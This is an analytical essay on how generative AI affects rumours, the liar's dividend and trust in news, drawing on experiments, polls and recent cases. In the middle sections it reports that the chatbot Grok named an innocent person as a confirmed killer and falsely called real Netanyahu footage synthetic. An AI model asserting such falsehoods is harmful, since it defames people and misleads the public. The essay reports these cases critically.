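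*Bank Run, Interrupted*, a paper in Management Science, models how withdrawals could spread after a panic post goes viral. A language model simulated how a representative set of depositors would respond to the post, and the resulting withdrawal rates went into a simulated network in which one person's withdrawal could prompt another's. The paper checks the model's responses against human ones, so the method is a reasonable way to compare messages a bank might send. But simulated depositors have no savings to lose, so it can't show how many real customers would withdraw their money.

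Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* describes workshops where experts discussed a bank collapse caused by deepfakes. So far this is hypothetical, but ordinary rumours have already caused small runs. In May 2019, false WhatsApp messages about Metro Bank led some customers in west London to queue at a branch and empty their safe deposit boxes.

Fraud is a more established way for deepfakes to cause financial losses. Stockwell mentions employees who transferred money after mistaking a fake chief executive for the real one. Such a fraud can be very costly for one company, but it doesn't spread from customer to customer as a bank run does.

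### Rumours that came to nothing

*After the Vote*, a report by Open Measures, a company that monitors online threats, found no disruptive gatherings resulting from claims that the American midterm elections of November 2026 were rigged. Thousands of accounts were spreading these claims after the vote, at a time when AI tools could produce convincing fake evidence of fraud. The rumours mostly built on real power cuts, faulty machines and voting figures, which people presented as proof of a plot.

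The rumours faded considerably after Donald Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. When he later shared posts that questioned the voting machines, they excited some activists but didn't spread widely or bring people onto the streets. In January 2021, before generative AI was widely available, Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol after he told them the election had been stolen. A leader's encouragement seems to have mattered more than the supply of fakes, though two elections are too few to be sure and much else changed between them.

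### What AI added

AI has made the clearest difference when a claim was about something visible, such as a damaged bridge. It could have made much less difference in Southport, where the false claims were about a suspect's name and religion, because a picture can't show either and typing a false name is quicker than making a picture.

Generative AI has also made it cheaper to profit from rumours. The Independent cites a count of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight. When a site costs almost nothing to run, advertising on a few popular false stories can cover its costs. People did this before generative AI, but they had to write or copy the articles themselves.

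Chatbots are a newer source of rumours. They gave false answers after the shooting of Charlie Kirk, and Grok named an innocent person as the confirmed killer. Stockwell reports that the person was shocked, but not that anyone attacked them. An X user posted the same kind of falsehood after the Southport killings. If Grok had given people in Southport a Muslim name for the killer on 29 July 2024, it could have done as much harm as that post.

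## Does synthetic content make people doubt what is true?

Fakes can do harm even when they fool no one, because they give people a reason to doubt real recordings. Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, says in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) that he worries less about people falling for a fake than about bad actors dismissing something real as fake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, adds that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may come to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

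If synthetic content leads people to disbelieve true recordings, counting fakes underestimates the harm, because a fake can mislead only the people who see it, while people can doubt any recording. Experiments have found that people disbelieve true recordings in some conditions and not in others.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend as the probability a voter assigns to a genuine recording being fake.

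Suppose a recording shows a mayor taking a bribe, and a detection program has not flagged it. Let *q* be the share of such recordings that a voter thinks are fake, *s* the share of fakes the program catches, and *f* the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Then:

chance that the recording is fake = *q*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

The program catches 75 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings in this example. If it does not flag the mayor's recording, a voter who thinks 10 per cent of such recordings are fake should see a 3 per cent chance that this one is, and a voter who thinks half are fake should see a 21 per cent chance. The mayor's excuse is therefore about seven times as plausible to the second voter.

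The excuse therefore depends on people's beliefs about how common fakes are, so warnings that exaggerate the number of deepfakes could make a dishonest denial more believable.

Digital signatures that a forger can't copy would remove the excuse for dismissing signed recordings as fake, but would give people more reason to dismiss unsigned ones. If 90 of 100 recordings are genuine and their makers sign 80 of those, half of the 20 unsigned recordings are fake, so the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Someone who films a crime on an old phone that can't sign its videos would be less likely to be believed than before.

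In court, claiming that evidence is fake can help a defendant even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander at the International Criminal Court who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the audio. The claim could delay the trial and force both sides into an expensive dispute between experts.

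### Testing the excuse on voters

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the excuse in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. All four had left office, so the experiments couldn't affect an election.

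In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the politician making the remarks and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement claiming that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations.

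| Politician's response | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Politicians who falsely called a true report misinformation did well when the report was text. In the 2021 experiment, about 44 per cent of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the report misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician. The lie failed in three of four tests when the report was a video.

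The success of claiming misinformation against text reports has little to do with AI, since politicians were calling written reports "fake news" long before ChatGPT. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Voters may have given the politician the benefit of the doubt, as they might have done fifty years ago.

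The failures against video are reassuring, but the experiments are old. The last took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and awareness of deepfakes was already spreading. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 per cent in the 2021 experiment to 8 per cent in the 2022 one, though the two samples came from different survey websites.

A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), got a different result for video. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who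 read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

Most of that gain probably didn't come from doubt about the video, since Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the belief that it was manipulated accounts for 0.20 of the 1.2 points. An apology also confirms that the politician was drunk, so much of the gap between denying and apologizing may be a penalty for confessing. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, which is a better test of whether falsely calling a video a deepfake helps a politician. The American videos may also have been harder to deny because many participants had some familiarity with them, whereas the German clips were unfamiliar.

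More worryingly, people who read an apology from the politician rated one of the two clips at 4.09 on average, on a scale where 1 meant not manipulated and 4 meant undecided. They still weren't sure the footage was real, even though the politician had admitted everything. Slurred speech may be a special case, because anyone can fake it by slowing a video down, as someone did with footage of Nancy Pelosi in 2019.

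### Real recordings that people called fake

Politicians have noticed that they can dismiss real footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, a reporter asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing something out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was "probably AI", although his press team had indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI" (Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new “fake news”* (2025)). According to Newsday (2025), he also argued that the windows were sealed.

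False claims that a real recording is AI-generated don't always work. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tweeted that AI was behind a damaging recording, which investigators later found to be authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares the public's reactions to his tweet with reactions to a tweet containing a deepfake. People trusted Ardol's tweet less, and it seems to have deceived a smaller share of them. This is only one pair of tweets, but it goes against the idea that false denials fool more people than deepfakes do.

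The public sometimes doubts real footage without prompting from a politician. On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a video press briefing. Social media users claimed that he had six fingers in one frame and concluded that the video was AI-generated and he was dead. PolitiFact found the claim about his fingers baseless. An apparently AI-generated video of him lying injured in rubble had circulated the day before and supported the same rumour. The chatbot Grok then told X users that the real footage was synthetic and cited the six fingers as evidence, according to BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking site. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting" and that not everyone is able to do it.

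On 19 October 2026, the Oregon Journalism Project mistakenly reported that footage of a political candidate was a deepfake. The footage, from the same month, showed Nafisa Fai, a candidate for chair of the Washington County Commission, speaking in front of an upside-down American flag, which people often display as a protest. A supporter of Fai's campaign had given the newsroom a different video, in which the flag was the right way up. Readers questioned the conflicting images, and the newsroom retracted the story the next day, as *Editor's Note, October 20* explains. The picture the newsroom had published was manipulated, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026).

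Fai said she would never intentionally have spoken in front of such a flag. *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that she won by 745 votes. The accusation could have mattered in a race that close, but the result doesn't show whether it lost her votes or won her sympathy.

The most serious case came before generative AI was widely available. Schiff and colleagues mention a video showing Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful military coup.

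### Better judgement or blanket doubt

Warning people about fakes can improve their ability to tell real pictures from fake ones, which researchers call *discernment*, or it can make them more suspicious of everything. Suppose someone believes 80 of every 100 real pictures and 50 of every 100 fakes, and after a warning believes only 30 of the fakes. If they still believe 80 of the real ones, their discernment has improved. If they now believe only 60 of the real ones, they have become more suspicious of both. In a feed of 990 real pictures and 10 fakes, this added suspicion would lead them to reject 2 more fakes than before, but also 198 more real pictures.

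Studies disagree on whether making people aware of misinformation also makes them doubt accurate information. Grohmann and colleagues cite studies in which this awareness made accurate information seem less credible. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people spot AI images without making them distrust real ones. The researchers contrast this with earlier work in which similar tips did increase scepticism. One of those earlier studies showed pictures alongside news headlines, so people may have been judging the claim as well as the picture. People see pictures in a similar way in news feeds, so the more hopeful result may not hold there.

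Tips about visual flaws also go out of date. Checking for extra fingers used to be good advice, but it misled people in the Netanyahu case.

Some people may already doubt much real content. In the Utah Valley University experiment on political videos, only half of those who saw a real video said it was real, though being asked may have made them suspicious.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

If people lose faith in what they see, they might give up on news altogether or turn to sources they trust. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper, let four researchers, one of whom works for the paper, test this on its readers. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

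In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94 per cent of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. A randomly chosen half tried to say which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. The other half saw similar but real pictures and named the countries where they were taken. Readers got 88 per cent of the geography questions right but only 28 per cent of the AI questions. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

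The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, from TikTok to the public broadcasters and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, but these drops were small, at 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations each. Trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91, on a scale with a maximum of 3.

Yet over the next three days, the same readers visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more often than the other group did. The difference then shrank, and by the third week it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, which means that roughly a third fewer had cancelled. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the true effect could be much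 smaller.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model of scarcity. Readers want accurate information, and AI makes every outlet less reliable, but a careful outlet can limit the damage. As an invented example, suppose a newspaper gets 95 stories in 100 right and a social media feed gets 80. AI fakes then add 20 errors per 100 stories to the feed but only 2 to the newspaper, because its checks catch the rest. The newspaper falls to 93 and the feed to 60. Readers are right to trust both less, but the newspaper's lead has grown from 15 stories to 33, so it is more worth reading than before. If the newspaper's checks were no better than the feed's, it would fall to 75, its lead would still be 15, and readers would have less reason to pay for it.

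The result may not apply to people who trust no newspaper, because almost everyone in the experiment already paid for this newspaper and gave it close to the highest possible trust rating. Visits didn't rise among light readers, even though the quiz worried them as much as it worried heavy readers. A survey in February 2026, with a different and smaller sample, found no lasting effect on concern or trust, so it is also unclear why the effect on subscriptions lasted. The team finished a second trial in October 2025 (*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, 2025), which should help show whether the first result was due to chance.

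### Trust was already falling

Trust in the news is low in the United States, but it was falling long before generative AI could have affected it. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 55 per cent in 1999 to 33 per cent in 2026, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026). That is an average of about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, trust would have fallen by about 3 points between ChatGPT's release and the 2026 poll even without generative AI. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so an extra effect of a point or two from AI would be nearly impossible to detect.

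Recent changes in media trust don't suggest that AI is the main cause either. Trust was slightly higher in 2026 than at its record low in 2025, mainly because it rose sharply among Republicans (Saad, 2026, in *U.S. Media Trust*). Among Democrats, it has fallen from 76 per cent in 2018 to 50 per cent. Supporters of both parties are exposed to the same deepfakes, so a swing in one party more likely reflects politics.

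Confidence in institutions shows a similar pattern. Average confidence in American institutions has been below 30 per cent in Gallup's polls for five years in a row (Saad, 2026, *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*). The first of those polls was in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from AI, which could be slowing a recovery in trust or adding to a decline that has other causes. The polls also don't measure whether people believe recordings. Someone can distrust newspapers because they seem biased and still believe every video they see, or trust newspapers and doubt videos. Researchers could measure this better by showing people the same kinds of genuine recordings every year and asking whether they believe them.

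### Trusting the source instead

Readers have never been able to tell from a text's appearance whether it is true. Anyone can type a false quotation, so readers look at who published it. If video becomes as easy to fake as text, people can treat it the same way. Simon and Altay give the example of a poor-quality phone video that people trust because the BBC shared it, which suggests that many already do.

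The experiments by Schiff and colleagues suggest roughly how much harm this change might do. If voters come to treat video as they treat text, a politician who lies about a video might gain about 0.2 standard deviations of support, as politicians already do when they lie about a written report. That would make politicians harder to hold to account, but democracies already have this problem with written reports. The figure may be too high, because the researchers removed most signs of which news outlet had reported the scandal. In real life, voters could take into account that an outlet they trusted had checked the recording.

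Relying on sources has its own weaknesses. The Oregon newsroom relied on a source and got the story wrong, although readers' questions led to a correction within a day. People who ask a chatbot are also relying on a source, and Grok was wrong about Netanyahu. If Republicans and Democrats trust different outlets, they can still disagree about whether an event took place.

Doubt about what is real could most hurt people whom viewers have no reason to trust yet. A stranger's phone video of soldiers beating a prisoner used to be persuasive because of what it showed. If viewers now wait for a known organisation to vouch for such a video, it may have no effect until one does, and some videos will never get that endorsement.
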